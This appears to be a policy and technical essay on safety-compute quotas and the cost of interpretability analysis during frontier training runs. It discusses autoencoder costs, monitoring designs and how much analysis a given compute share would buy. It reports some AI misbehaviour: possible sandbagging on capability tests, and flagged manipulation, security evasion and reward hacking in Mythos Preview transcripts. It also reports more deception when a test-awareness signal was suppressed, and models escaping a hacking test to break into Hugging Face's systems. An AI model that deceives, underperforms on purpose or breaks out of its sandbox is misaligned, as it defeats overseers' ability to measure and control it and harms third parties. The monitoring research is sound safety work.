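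SB 53 could still give a voluntary share some legal force. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies publish their compute disclosures in the frameworks the law requires, because the law penalises misreporting. If a company also put a minimum share for safety in its framework, it would have to comply with that minimum. The pressure would be modest, because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas a fifth of OpenAI's compute cost nearly $1.4 billion in 2024. The company could also lower the minimum by revising its framework, but it would have to publish and explain the change.

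### For and against a fixed number

A fixed share gives outsiders something specific to ask about. The senators who wrote to OpenAI in 2024 could ask for its actual percentage because the company had promised one. If companies report their shares regularly, outsiders can notice when a share shrinks and compare shares between companies. Both require stable definitions, which OpenAI's pledge lacked. Anthropic acknowledges that comparisons between developers still need common methods and independent checks.

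The AI Futures Project adds that compute minimums are harder for a government to abuse than rules based on risk assessments, because a minimum applies equally to every frontier company and an auditor who ignores a violation is easier to catch than one whose judgement of risk is biased. The group also worries that if a regulator only required companies to keep near-term risk low, they would have little reason to fund research that would be useful only much later. Much interpretability research is of this kind, so a reserved share would help it more than it would help safety work that companies need before their next release.

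The obvious objection is that the numbers are arbitrary. Parity with capability spending and the safety costs of nuclear plants are both reasons to spend a lot, but neither shows how much compute AI safety research can use well. The AI Futures Project proposes starting low and adjusting the number as auditors see what the compute produces. That is sensible, but changing the number often would lose some of the clarity that made it attractive.

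A minimum also rewards spending whether or not it achieves anything. A company short of its target could run large experiments of little value, or count work it would have done anyway. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, describes a system that could nearly satisfy some of these proposals by itself. For example, a company that added that overhead to all its other work and counted it as safety could report a share of one-sixth without doing any research. Publishing the work, as the AI Futures Project suggests, would at least let other researchers see whether it was useful.

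A single percentage also doesn't adjust for differences in risk. At the end of 2025, 5 percent of all compute would have been about 30,000 H100-equivalents at the smallest of the five leading developers in Epoch AI's estimates and 85,000 at the largest. That difference reflects the size of the companies, not how dangerous their models were. The AI Futures Project raises a related objection to its own proposal, which is that giving capability research a constant percentage of compute would cause most of the delay while models are still relatively weak. The group would prefer to slow down later, when the risk is higher and AI systems can do more of the safety research.

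One reply is to make the share depend on capability or risk. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls such rules conditional pacing, and ptd's proposal is a simple example. However, someone then has to measure the capability or risk. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might make their models underperform on capability tests to avoid stricter limits, though it thinks auditors could probably detect this.

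Amodei instead favours letting the government block models that reach certain capabilities without corresponding improvements in safety and security. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees and prefers caps on research compute. This is a change of emphasis for the AI Futures Project, which in August described limits based on assessed risk as the ideal system if governments could run it well. By December it argued that this approach was wrong for now.

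A rule based on safety results could in principle lead developers to analyze models mid-run without any reserved share of compute. If a regulator refused to let a training run continue until the developer had examined the model's internals, the developer would have a strong reason to find the chips. But the regulator would need methods that reliably distinguish a safe checkpoint from a dangerous one, and current detectors still have trouble transferring from one model to another. A reserved share can be set before such methods exist, and it could supply compute for the research needed to develop them. For this purpose, a fixed minimum is the better starting point, even if a rule based on results would be better later.

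### Interpretability in the proposals

Bengio and colleagues list interpretability among the research problems that the extra money should address. They also want ways to assess, before developers train and deploy a system, whether it is inclined to use dangerous capabilities. They do not set aside part of the third for either, and the same money would have to cover defences against cyberattacks, biological risks and influence operations.

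Amodei writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it", but he does not specify a share of compute for that work. The legislation he proposes would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. Both are useful times to check for danger, but a long training run could pass between them without anyone having to examine a checkpoint. Anthropic's 6 percent figure covers all safety research, so it does not show how much compute interpretability received, or whether any of that compute went to models still in training.

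The AI Futures Project's August proposal says safety work may need a lot of compute either in advance, to solve scientific problems, or while a model is in use, to monitor it. It does not mention interpretability research or analysis during training. In Dean and Larsen's categories, analysis during training would probably count as non-capability research if the developer used it only to look for danger, and as capability research if the developer also used the findings to make the model more capable.

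The August proposal's publication rule could also discourage this work. The group recognises that a company may keep its latest code and algorithms out of published safety experiments because competitors would see them. An unfinished frontier model is even more sensitive, because a detailed study of its internals could reveal how the company built it. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold particular details, but waiting for an answer would use up time during the training run. A company could avoid these difficulties and still meet its minimum by studying an older model instead.

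## What it costs to examine a model while it trains

Running a checkpoint and recording its activations takes very little compute compared with training the model. Most of the compute used to examine a model goes to training new sparse autoencoders and interpreting their features. In the illustration below, which uses assumed figures for a large model, reading activations takes about 0.01 percent of the training run's compute, and training an autoencoder for every layer takes about 2 percent. Reusing tools from one checkpoint to the next could greatly reduce the second figure, although most of the evidence for this comes from small models.

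### The cost of one checkpoint

A model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token it processes, a multiplication and an addition. Training also works backwards through the network to calculate how to change each weight, which takes about four more. Training a model with N weights on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and for these models N counts only the active weights.

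Suppose a model has 1 trillion active weights and its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens. The run takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 112 million GPU-hours on H100s running at 30 percent of their peak. A cluster of 50,000 H100s would finish in about three months.

The analysis team starts by loading a checkpoint onto its own chips. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights fill 2 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the team needs at least 25 chips to hold them. Inactive weights need memory too, so the team could need several times as many chips. Copying the weights takes almost no computation, but the team occupies those chips for as long as it works on the checkpoint.

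Next, the team runs text through the model. It doesn't change any weights, so it skips the backward step and uses only 2NT operations for T tokens. For 8 billion tokens, this comes to 1.6 × 10²² operations, or about 15,000 H100-hours. As a share of training compute, this is 2NT/(6ND), or T/(3D), which doesn't depend on the model's size. Reading 8 billion tokens takes 0.013 percent of the compute of any run that trains on 20 trillion.

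Saving the activations is harder. If each of 100 layers produces a list of 16,384 numbers for every token, and each number takes two bytes, the activations for 8 billion tokens take up about 26 petabytes. The team could instead feed the activations straight into the tools it is training and then discard them, but it would have to rerun the model whenever it wanted to retrain a tool with different settings.

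*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind made this choice when it trained a large public set of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. The researchers calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They would prefer streaming if they knew the right settings in advance, and a team that has already analysed several checkpoints of the same model might know them. Stored activations also have to reach the chips fast enough. Training one autoencoder on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at full speed required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk. In the illustration, reading one layer's activations in a day would require about 3 gigabytes per second, and reading all the layers' activations would require 300.

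Training the autoencoders is the first step that takes a lot of compute. An autoencoder that turns d activations into m features has about dm weights in the half that finds the features and another dm in the half that rebuilds the activations. Each weight takes six operations per token, like any other weight in training, so training on T tokens takes about 12dmT operations. With 16,384 activations and 16 million features, one autoencoder has 524 billion weights, more than half as many as the model uses for each token. Training it on 8 billion tokens takes 0.02 percent of the main run's compute, and training one for each of the 100 layers takes 2.1 percent.

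Much of this arithmetic is unnecessary, because nearly all the features are zero for any given token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes software written for OpenAI that skips most of the multiplications by zero. In theory, it can reduce the compute needed to train the autoencoder by up to a factor of six, since only the forward pass through the feature-finding half still uses every weight. A sixfold reduction would bring the 2.1 percent down to about 0.35 percent.

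Probes need very little compute on this scale. A linear probe has one weight per activation plus a constant term, for a total of 16,385 learned numbers here. Running the model on a million labelled tokens takes about two H100-hours, and fitting a probe to every layer then adds less than a second of arithmetic. Probes also take little compute to run. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) cites evidence that they can detect high-stakes conversations with much less compute than a language model that reads the text.

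However, the labels can take a lot of compute to produce. The detectors in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* trained almost instantly, but they learned from misalignment scores for 100 to 160 checkpoints per model, which the researchers produced by testing each checkpoint's behaviour.

### Finding and testing the features that matter

The 100 autoencoders in the illustration would produce 1.6 billion unnamed features. Researchers often ask a language model to name such features. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 the ten passages that activated a feature most strongly, with about 100 tokens from each. If a developer did this for every feature, using a labelling model as large as the one under study, the labelling would use about 2.7 percent as much compute as the training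 run, more than the autoencoders themselves use.

It takes less compute to start from a behaviour and search for features that contribute to it. Gao and colleagues wrote prompts that the model could continue in a good or a bad way, then worked backwards from the difference between its scores for the two continuations. This method ranks features by estimated influence and takes only a few passes through the model. They used it on GPT-2, a small older model, and quickly found features for profanity and for sexual content involving children.

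Monitoring longer texts takes more compute, because each autoencoder processes every token. One autoencoder of the size in the illustration adds about a quarter to the compute needed to run the model. Using all 100 raises the total to about 27 times the compute needed to run the model alone, so a team would probably monitor a few layers.

A feature can be active without affecting what the model does, so researchers test it by strengthening or suppressing it while the model runs and checking whether the behaviour changes. When Gao and colleagues pushed the profanity feature to negative values, the model swore much less. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found features that could make Alibaba's Qwen3 models refuse requests. In the illustration, testing 100 features at five strengths on 200 prompts, with 1,000 tokens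 each time, would take about 190 H100-hours. If each test were a 100,000-token task for an AI agent, the total would be about 19,000 H100-hours, which is less than 0.02 percent of the training run.

People then have to judge the results, and no formula covers that. At one minute per feature, one person would need about 13,000 working years to review all 1.6 billion features. A more realistic review of 500 suspicious features, at 15 minutes each, would take three weeks. More reviewers would shorten this, but they would need to know the model and the methods well.

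| Step in the illustration | Formula | Share of training run | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model | 6ND | 100% | 112 million |
| Read 1 million labelled tokens and train probes at every layer | about 2NT | 0.000002% | 2 |
| Read activations on 8 billion tokens | 2NT | 0.013% | 15,000 |
| Train an autoencoder for one layer | 12dmT | 0.021% | 24,000 |
| Train autoencoders for all 100 layers | 1,200dmT | 2.1% | 2.4 million |
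| The same, with the largest theoretical saving | 200dmT | 0.35% | 390,000 |
| Have a language model label every feature | 2N × 1,000 tokens per feature | 2.7% | 3 million |
| Test 100 features by intervention | 2NT | 0.0002% | 190 |

*All figures are illustrative. They assume that every step runs at 30 percent of the chips' peak speed. Small jobs and text generation usually run less efficiently, so their chip-hours would be higher.*

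### Measured costs

Gemma Scope is the best-documented large project of this kind. Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google DeepMind (2024) put the same work at about 15 percent of the compute for training Gemma 2 9B, not counting compute used by the larger model that helped train it.

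This is several times the 2 percent in the illustration, partly because Google DeepMind wanted a library that other researchers could use for many purposes. It trained autoencoders at three places in every layer of two models and in selected layers of a third, trying several sizes and levels of sparsity. It released more than 2,000 autoencoders. The 15 percent is the compute used for the entire library as a share of the compute used to train a single 9-billion-parameter model.

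A single autoencoder was much more manageable. One with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds to process a batch on eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips. At the project's batch size of 4,096 tokens, it would process 8 billion tokens in about a day.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on every layer of five models from the next generation of Gemma, with up to 27 billion parameters. They still describe good sets of autoencoders as resource-intensive compared with probes. Because a model may spread one concept over several layers, they also trained tools that follow features across layers. The simplest version of such a tool needs a hundred times as much compute to cover ten times as many layers. They skipped zeros, as Gao and colleagues had done, so that compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They also saved compute by starting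 from autoencoders they had already trained on single layers.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI worked closer to the scale of a frontier model. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens, but for only one layer. They found that larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy, and that the number of tokens needed to finish training an autoencoder grows as about the 0.65 power of its number of features. Doubling the features therefore takes about 1.6 times as many tokens and three times as much compute.

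They could not train the largest autoencoder to that point, which they attribute to "compute constraints". The project belonged to the interpretability group of the Superalignment team, and Sutskever and Leike were among its authors.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used a later OpenAI autoencoder that had only 2.1 million features but was trained on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations over 136 billion tokens. With activations as wide as those in the illustration, training it would take a little over twice as much compute as training one of the autoencoders there. Developers can thus analyse a single layer much more thoroughly than the illustration assumes and still use well under a tenth of a percent of the compute for a large training run.

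Small experiments now take very little compute. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports training runs on 50 million tokens that take about 13 minutes on one H100. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) describes an autoencoder that works at several levels of sparsity, so researchers need not train a separate one for each. That whole project used about 20 days on one H100, including preliminary experiments. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, improved ordinary autoencoders by changing how they trained on the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical budget. Replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction makes the model's predictions worse, and this change reduced that decline by 20 to 50 percent.

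Training autoencoders for every layer of a model is still expensive outside the largest companies. He et al. used 14 Nvidia H20 chips and covered every layer of the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they released autoencoders for only the first nine layers, and they describe training full sets for large models as "highly resource-intensive".

### Reusing tools on the next checkpoint

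If each checkpoint needed new autoencoders for every layer, examining ten checkpoints would take about a fifth as much compute as the training run in the illustration. How much of that compute a developer can save depends on how quickly the model's internals change.

A model's features change most at the beginning of training. Ge and colleagues followed features through 32 checkpoints of Pythia, a family of small open models, each with 154 saved checkpoints. Around step 1,000 of 143,000, most features shifted to directions nearly at right angles to their old ones. Before then, the models were mainly learning how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) found that features in two Pythia models appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1 percent of training than afterwards.

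Interpretability tools built at the end of training can fail on early checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examined the part of a Pythia model that turns its final activations into predictions. An autoencoder trained on the last checkpoint worked poorly on early ones. Training a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint fixed this, but these autoencoders used many more features at once. They also did not share a common list of features, so the researchers could not simply compare feature 500 at one checkpoint with feature 500 at the next.

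This failure matters less for safety than it might appear, because a model that has learned only word frequencies can't do much harm. Tools built later in training seem to stay useful for longer. OpenAI trained its persona autoencoder on the GPT-4o base model and used it to study versions that had gone through further training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* also tried an autoencoder trained only on the model from before fine-tuning. At each checkpoint, the researchers averaged the model's activations over 115 neutral prompts, converted the average into 256 features and measured how far these had moved from their starting values. Processing these prompts would take well under an H100-hour even in the illustration, if each had 1,000 tokens.

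Autoencoders can also keep working after large changes to a finished model. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested Google's autoencoder on a version of Gemma 3 1B with half its weights removed. The share of variation the autoencoder left unexplained rose from 1.1 to 2.4 percent with one removal method and to 7.7 percent with a cruder one. This is only indirect evidence about training, because removing weights does not teach a model anything new. A frozen autoencoder has no feature for a concept the model learns later, and the safety team may be looking for such a concept.

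Updating the autoencoder at each checkpoint would avoid this with a moderate amount of compute. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called SAE-Track, which starts each new autoencoder from the previous one. In the paper's main example, the first autoencoder needed 300 million training tokens and the later ones needed 5 or 15 million each. All 57 checkpoints together used about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with 17 billion if every autoencoder had started from scratch.

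If the same saving applied to the illustration, updating all 100 autoencoders would take about 0.1 percent of the training run's compute, or less than 0.02 percent with the full saving from skipping zeros. Nobody has shown that the two savings combine this well on a frontier model, and Xu and colleagues tested models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. It is encouraging, though, that Google used a similar shortcut in *Gemma Scope 2*. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the autoencoders for their base models to make those for the chat versions, which sped up training and made the two sets easier to compare.

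Xu and colleagues also found that features keep changing direction after their meaning has settled. A probe measures one fixed direction, so it could slowly lose accuracy even if the model still represents the same concept. Refitting a probe takes almost no compute, but the labels must still be correct for the new checkpoint.

Another approach is to train one tool on several checkpoints together. Ge and colleagues used crosscoders, which are autoencoders that share one list of features across all the checkpoints but rebuild each checkpoint's activations separately. A feature's strength in each reconstruction shows when it appeared and whether it lasted. Most features that emerged during training remained in more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. Removing a few dozen features could disrupt the model's performance on simple grammar and pattern-completion tasks, which suggests that the crosscoder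 had found features that matter for those tasks.

The compute a crosscoder needs grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints, so a 32-checkpoint crosscoder for a single layer would take about 0.7 percent of the run's compute in the illustration. It also needs activations from every checkpoint before it can train, so it is better suited to studying a run afterward than to giving warnings during it. A crosscoder for just the latest two checkpoints would be more practical during the run. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes how to score each feature from 0 to 1, where 0 means it belongs to the earlier checkpoint and 1 means it belongs to the later one. A safety team could then concentrate on features with scores near 1.

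An even simpler method is to train separate autoencoders and match their features afterwards. *Features have life history. And we should care* pairs features that respond to the same texts and accepts a match only if their similarity is at least 0.5. Some unmatched features will be new, but others will be unmatched only because the two autoencoders divided up the activations differently.

Barez and colleagues distinguish research on how mechanisms form from research that uses changes between checkpoints to predict failures or guide training. Most of these studies belong to the first group, and all the pretraining studies use small models. Outside researchers have little choice but to use small models. In Xu and colleagues' list, Pythia and the OLMo models offer many intermediate checkpoints, while Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 offer none. Only the developers can currently test the methods on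 frontier pretraining runs.

### What developers report doing during training

Developers publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests. According to the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used autoencoder features and other interpretability methods in its alignment assessment. The company also tested several snapshots of the model to see how dangerous capabilities developed during training, but those tests measured only what the snapshots could do, which doesn't require access to activations.

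Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to mid-run analysis. It has a section on large-scale monitoring of internal activations in transcripts from reinforcement learning. According to *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the card, an automated system periodically sampled these transcripts and checked features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a reward without doing the intended task). According to further notes in *White-Box Interpretability*, the system flagged transcripts in which a feature's activity reached the 99th percentile. It found cases of strategic manipulation, attempts to get around security, and rule-breaking accompanied by features linked to guilt.

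This kind of monitoring avoids much of the compute used in the illustration. Reinforcement learning produces the transcripts anyway, so a developer can record the activations as the model writes them or run a sample through the model again. The developer can also reuse an autoencoder trained on an earlier snapshot. If a team in the illustration sampled 100 million tokens a week, running each week's sample through the model again would take about 190 H100-hours.

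If the percentile threshold is calculated from the same transcripts being checked, the system flags about 1 percent of them for each feature whether the model is behaving well or badly. This helps reviewers find the most suspicious cases, but it does not show whether a checkpoint is safe enough for training to continue. A developer that wanted a stopping rule would need to set the threshold using an earlier checkpoint or known examples of misbehaviour.

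Monitoring also depends on the company's other processes working. In its risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls the model its best aligned so far. It also reports finding errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes during development, though it did not consider the errors a significant safety risk. Extra compute would not necessarily have prevented them, since such errors can come from faulty code or a missed check.

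### How reliable the results are

Low compute requirements matter only if the results are informative, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. Lieberum and colleagues called autoencoders "an immature technique" in 2024 and noted that researchers had no agreed measure of their quality. A year later, McDougall and colleagues still listed validating the reliability of autoencoders as unfinished work.

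Autoencoders can miss or distort a lot of what a model has learned. When Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions from their largest autoencoder, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. A safety team can find a dangerous feature without a perfect reconstruction, and OpenAI's persona feature reacted to bad training data before behavioural tests did. But if a search finds nothing, the model may still have a dangerous feature that the autoencoder missed.

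Measuring the quality of an autoencoder is also hard. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested several released sets of autoencoders, and the researchers had to decide how to treat activations far larger than the rest. Google's sets exclude the tokens that start and end a text, where such activations often occur. Another set, Qwen Scope, removes very large activations without specifying the exact limit, so the researchers tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median. A developer comparing checkpoints would have to settle these choices beforehand, because changing them between checkpoints could change the results even if the model stayed the same.

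Names for features can mislead reviewers too. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" would score well on a common test because it includes every case where the feature is active, even though it also includes many where it is not. For its card, Anthropic used a model trained to describe activations in ordinary language, and *White-Box Interpretability* warns that this model may make things up. Anthropic gave more weight to concepts that the descriptions mentioned consistently at different points in a text. That guards against random errors, but a model with a systematic bias could repeat the same mistake everywhere.

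Interventions provide better evidence, and they sometimes contradict what a direction's name suggests. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, strengthening directions linked to positive emotions made Mythos Preview take more destructive actions, while strengthening those linked to negative emotions reduced them. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that suppressing the model's internal sense of being tested made it behave more deceptively, another effect that reading transcripts would not have revealed. Both results show that the internal signal affected behaviour, but not how many other signals the researchers missed.

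Tracking features across checkpoints introduces further errors. Xu and colleagues saw some features change meaning while keeping the same index. In one of their models, nearly all the activations briefly pointed in the same direction early in training, which disrupted the tracking. They describe SAE-Track as a research tool that is not meant to enforce strict consistency between checkpoints.

More compute can help with some of these problems. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes a method that finds much the same features from different random starting points. It takes more compute to train than the usual autoencoders, and about 69 percent of that compute goes to repeatedly refining which features to use. A team could also train several ordinary autoencoders and trust only the features that recur, but training three would take three times as much compute as training one. The lowest estimates of the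 compute needed for mid-run analysis may therefore be too low for decisions as important as stopping a training run.

A developer could check its detectors by making copies of a checkpoint, deliberately training some of them to misbehave, and asking a team that doesn't know which is which to find them. In the illustration, training 24 copies on 100 million tokens each would take about 13,500 H100-hours, slightly less than reading the activations on 8 billion tokens. The test would give an error rate for the detectors on that model and help the developer set an alarm threshold for a new model. The error rate would be least trustworthy for misalignment that develops by itself over months of training, because such misalignment may look quite different inside the model from a flaw researchers add in a day.

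## How much analysis a given share would buy, and when

A developer that gives safety 6 percent of its research compute, as Anthropic did in one week of July 2026, could run about four full analyses of a frontier model during the model's training. With a 20 percent share, it could run about thirteen. Both numbers depend on assumed inputs, and a method of analysis that needed less compute would raise them more than a larger share would. The timing of the compute also matters, because a company can meet an annual target without giving its interpretability team any chips in the week a checkpoint appears.

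### From a share to a number of checkpoints

Suppose a developer has 100 units of research compute in a year, and its final training run takes 15 of them. Safety research gets 6 units and uses a fifth of them, or 1.2 units, for mid-run analysis. A full analysis of one checkpoint, with new sparse autoencoders for every layer, takes about 2 percent of the run's compute, or 0.3 units, so the team can analyse four checkpoints. If safety research gets 20 units and divides them the same way, the team has 4 units for mid-run analysis and can analyse thirteen checkpoints. In a three-month run, the larger share allows one analysis a week instead of one every three weeks.

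In general, the number of mid-run analyses a share allows is n = (s × m) / (r × c), where s is safety's share of research compute, m is the fraction of that share spent on mid-run analysis, r is the final run's share of research compute, and c is the compute one analysis uses as a fraction of the final run's compute.

The table below replaces the assumed 15 percent for r with Epoch AI's estimates for the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. The other assumptions are unchanged.

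| Final runs' share of research compute | Checkpoints with a 6% safety share | Checkpoints with a 20% safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% (OpenAI) | 6 | 21 |
| 12.3% (Z.ai) | 5 | 16 |
| 15% (assumed) | 4 | 13 |
| 22.6% (MiniMax) | 3 | 9 |

*Illustrative figures, rounded to the nearest checkpoint.*

OpenAI's 9.6 percent covers several models, but GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of it. The geometric midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's cluster size, training time and chip price give a cost of about $390 million, or 8 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. If each analysis cost 2 percent of the run it examined, a team could have used its 1.2 units to analyse about eight checkpoints of GPT-4.5 alone, or six checkpoints of every model.

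These percentages are shares of spending, so they hold only if the analysis keeps its chips as busy as the training run does. If it keeps them a third as busy, each analysis takes three times as many chip-hours, and the team in the original example can analyze one checkpoint instead of four.

The final run's share also changes from one model to the next. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI describes GPT-5 as an exception and expects that training runs could start growing quickly again. If a run doubled in size while research compute stayed the same, a fixed safety share would cover half as many analyses.

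A share would cover more analyses if a training run used less than 15 percent of a year's research compute. The illustrative run in the discussion of costs took 112 million H100-hours, which is 15 percent of what about 85,000 H100s provide in a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. If half of them did research, that would be seven times the 85,000, and a 6 percent share would cover 28 analyses of a run that size. The true number is likely to be lower, because Anthropic's runs have probably grown along with its fleet.

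The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the four checkpoints in the original illustration.

| Assumption | Range tried | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Final run's share of research compute | 22.6% to 9.6% | 3 to 6 |
| Safety's share of research compute | 6% to 20% | 4 to 13 |
| Part of safety compute spent on mid-run analysis | 5% to 50% | 1 to 10 |
| Cost of one analysis, as a share of the run | 4.8% to 0.1% | 2 to 80 |

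*Illustrative figures. The 4.8 percent adds the cost of having a language model label every feature. The 0.1 percent assumes that the team updates the previous checkpoint's autoencoders instead of training new ones.*

The amount of compute each analysis takes matters most by a wide margin. A developer with a 6 percent share and a working method for updating its autoencoders could examine six times as many checkpoints as one with a 20 percent share that started from scratch each time. The first developer would use 0.3 units to train one full set of autoencoders, leaving 0.9 units for 60 updates, or about two every three days. Researchers have tested such updates only on small models, so a cautious developer would still reserve enough compute for several full analyses.

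The part of safety compute that goes to mid-run analysis ranks next or close to it, depending on how wide a range of values seems plausible. The one-fifth in the illustration is a guess, and a company could raise its safety share from 6 to 20 percent and use all of the increase for something else.

### Chips in the right week

In the illustration, 1.2 units are about 9 million H100-hours, or roughly 1,000 chips running all year. A full analysis takes 2.2 million H100-hours, which is three months on 1,000 chips, so the first results would arrive at about the time training ended. To finish in three days, the team would need 31,000 chips, then hardly any until the next full analysis.

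Updating existing autoencoders suits a small, steady supply of compute much better. An update takes about 112,000 H100-hours, or less than five days on 1,000 chips.

A developer could promise a pooled annual share of its compute for safety, attach a reserve to each training run, or give the safety team its own cluster. The table shows a plausible version of each.

| Design | Who has priority when a checkpoint appears | What happens to unused hours | Does the run wait for results? |
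|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled annual share | Whoever the company's schedulers favour that week | They carry over until the end of the year | No |
| Reserve attached to each run | The analysis team, up to the size of the reserve | They carry over to the analysis of the next run | At checkpoints agreed before the run starts |
| Standing separate cluster | The analysis team | They are lost unless the team lends out the chips | Only if a separate rule requires it |

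A pooled share wastes the least compute, because other teams use the chips whenever the safety team doesn't need them. It also lets the safety team use a lot of compute before a run, when it is building and testing its tools. But if training runs from March to June, the developer could refuse every request until July, hand over the full amount by December, and truthfully report that it kept its promise. OpenAI's Superalignment team had similar requests refused. A guaranteed response time would help. For instance, the developer could promise 30,000 chips within two days of each agreed checkpoint and report every missed deadline.

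A reserve attached to a run fixes the timing of the analysis by putting it in the training plan. Four full analyses would add 8 percent to the compute budget of the illustrative run, and thirteen would add 26 percent. If the run grows, the reserve grows with it. If unused hours went back to the training team, that team would gain whenever an analysis started late or ended early, so it is safer to save those hours for analysing the next model.

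This design is weak because it covers only the final runs, and most research compute goes to other work. A large experimental model that staff began using internally would have no reserve unless the rule covered it. A developer could also avoid the reserve by describing a long run as several short ones, or by labeling a run experimental until it was nearly finished. Setting the threshold by the amount of compute, regardless of the run's purpose, would make both harder.

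A safety team with its own cluster never has to ask for chips. However, a cluster sized for average use is too slow for full analyses, and one large enough for them would sit mostly idle between checkpoints. The team could lend out its spare chips if it could take them back at short notice. The cluster would also need the same protection as the training cluster, since it would hold copies of the same weights. It could also become outdated, a real risk given reports that OpenAI's Superalignment team received the company's oldest hardware.

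Combining a run's reserve with a small cluster would probably work best. In the illustration, the reserve could provide 0.3 units for one full set of autoencoders early in the run. The other 0.9 units would supply about 770 chips all year, enough to update the whole set every six days during training and to develop new tools afterwards. This uses no more compute than four full analyses and leaves much shorter gaps between examinations.

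### The cost of making a run wait

Leaving the training cluster idle while waiting for results can cost more than the analysis. The illustrative cluster's 50,000 chips provide 1.2 million H100-hours a day. At $2 per H100-hour, which Epoch AI treats as typical for GPT-4.5's training period, an idle day costs $2.4 million. Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5 itself imply a cost of $1.4 million to $7.2 million a day.

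| Length of wait | Idle H100-hours | As a share of the run | Cost at $2 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3.6 million | 3.2% | $7 million |
| 2 weeks | 16.8 million | 15% | $34 million |
| 3 weeks | 25.2 million | 22.5% | $50 million |
| 6 weeks | 50.4 million | 45% | $101 million |

*Illustrative figures for a cluster of 50,000 H100s on which no other work runs during the wait.*

A three-day wait therefore uses up 3.6 million H100-hours for an analysis that needs 2.2 million. The developer could avoid most of this by running the analysis on the training cluster itself. All 50,000 chips could in principle finish it in under two days, although moving the activations fast enough would be difficult. More chips would not speed up human review. If the run had to wait three weeks while one reviewer went through 500 suspicious features, the idle chips would waste more than ten times as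 much compute as the analysis needs.

Often the developer can keep training while the team analyzes a checkpoint, and go back to that checkpoint if the results are bad. With a three-day analysis, going back would waste the same 3.6 million H100-hours as pausing the run, but only when the team found a serious problem. If that happened once in ten checkpoints, the average loss would be 360,000 H100-hours per checkpoint.

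This works only if three more days of training are safe. They probably are in pretraining, where the model takes no actions. In reinforcement learning, developers often let the model run code and use tools, and it could do damage before the results came back. OpenAI seems to make a similar distinction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries, as a goal to work towards.

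### OpenAI's monitoring and pauses

OpenAI already counts the compute for one kind of safety work as part of training. In July 2026, some of its models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The next month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a new monitoring system. Classifiers check the model's activations at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. These use more compute and read the model's actions and any available reasoning. If an alert indicates that the model may have crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

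OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it monitors, with large differences between workloads. That is much less than 20 percent of a training run, because only part of the run is inference. In reinforcement learning, generating attempts at a task is inference, but updating the weights afterward is not. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 5 of the 15 units in the illustrative run, and generating the attempts takes 3 of those 5. Monitoring would then use 0.6 units, half of what the 6 percent safety share provided for mid-run analysis.

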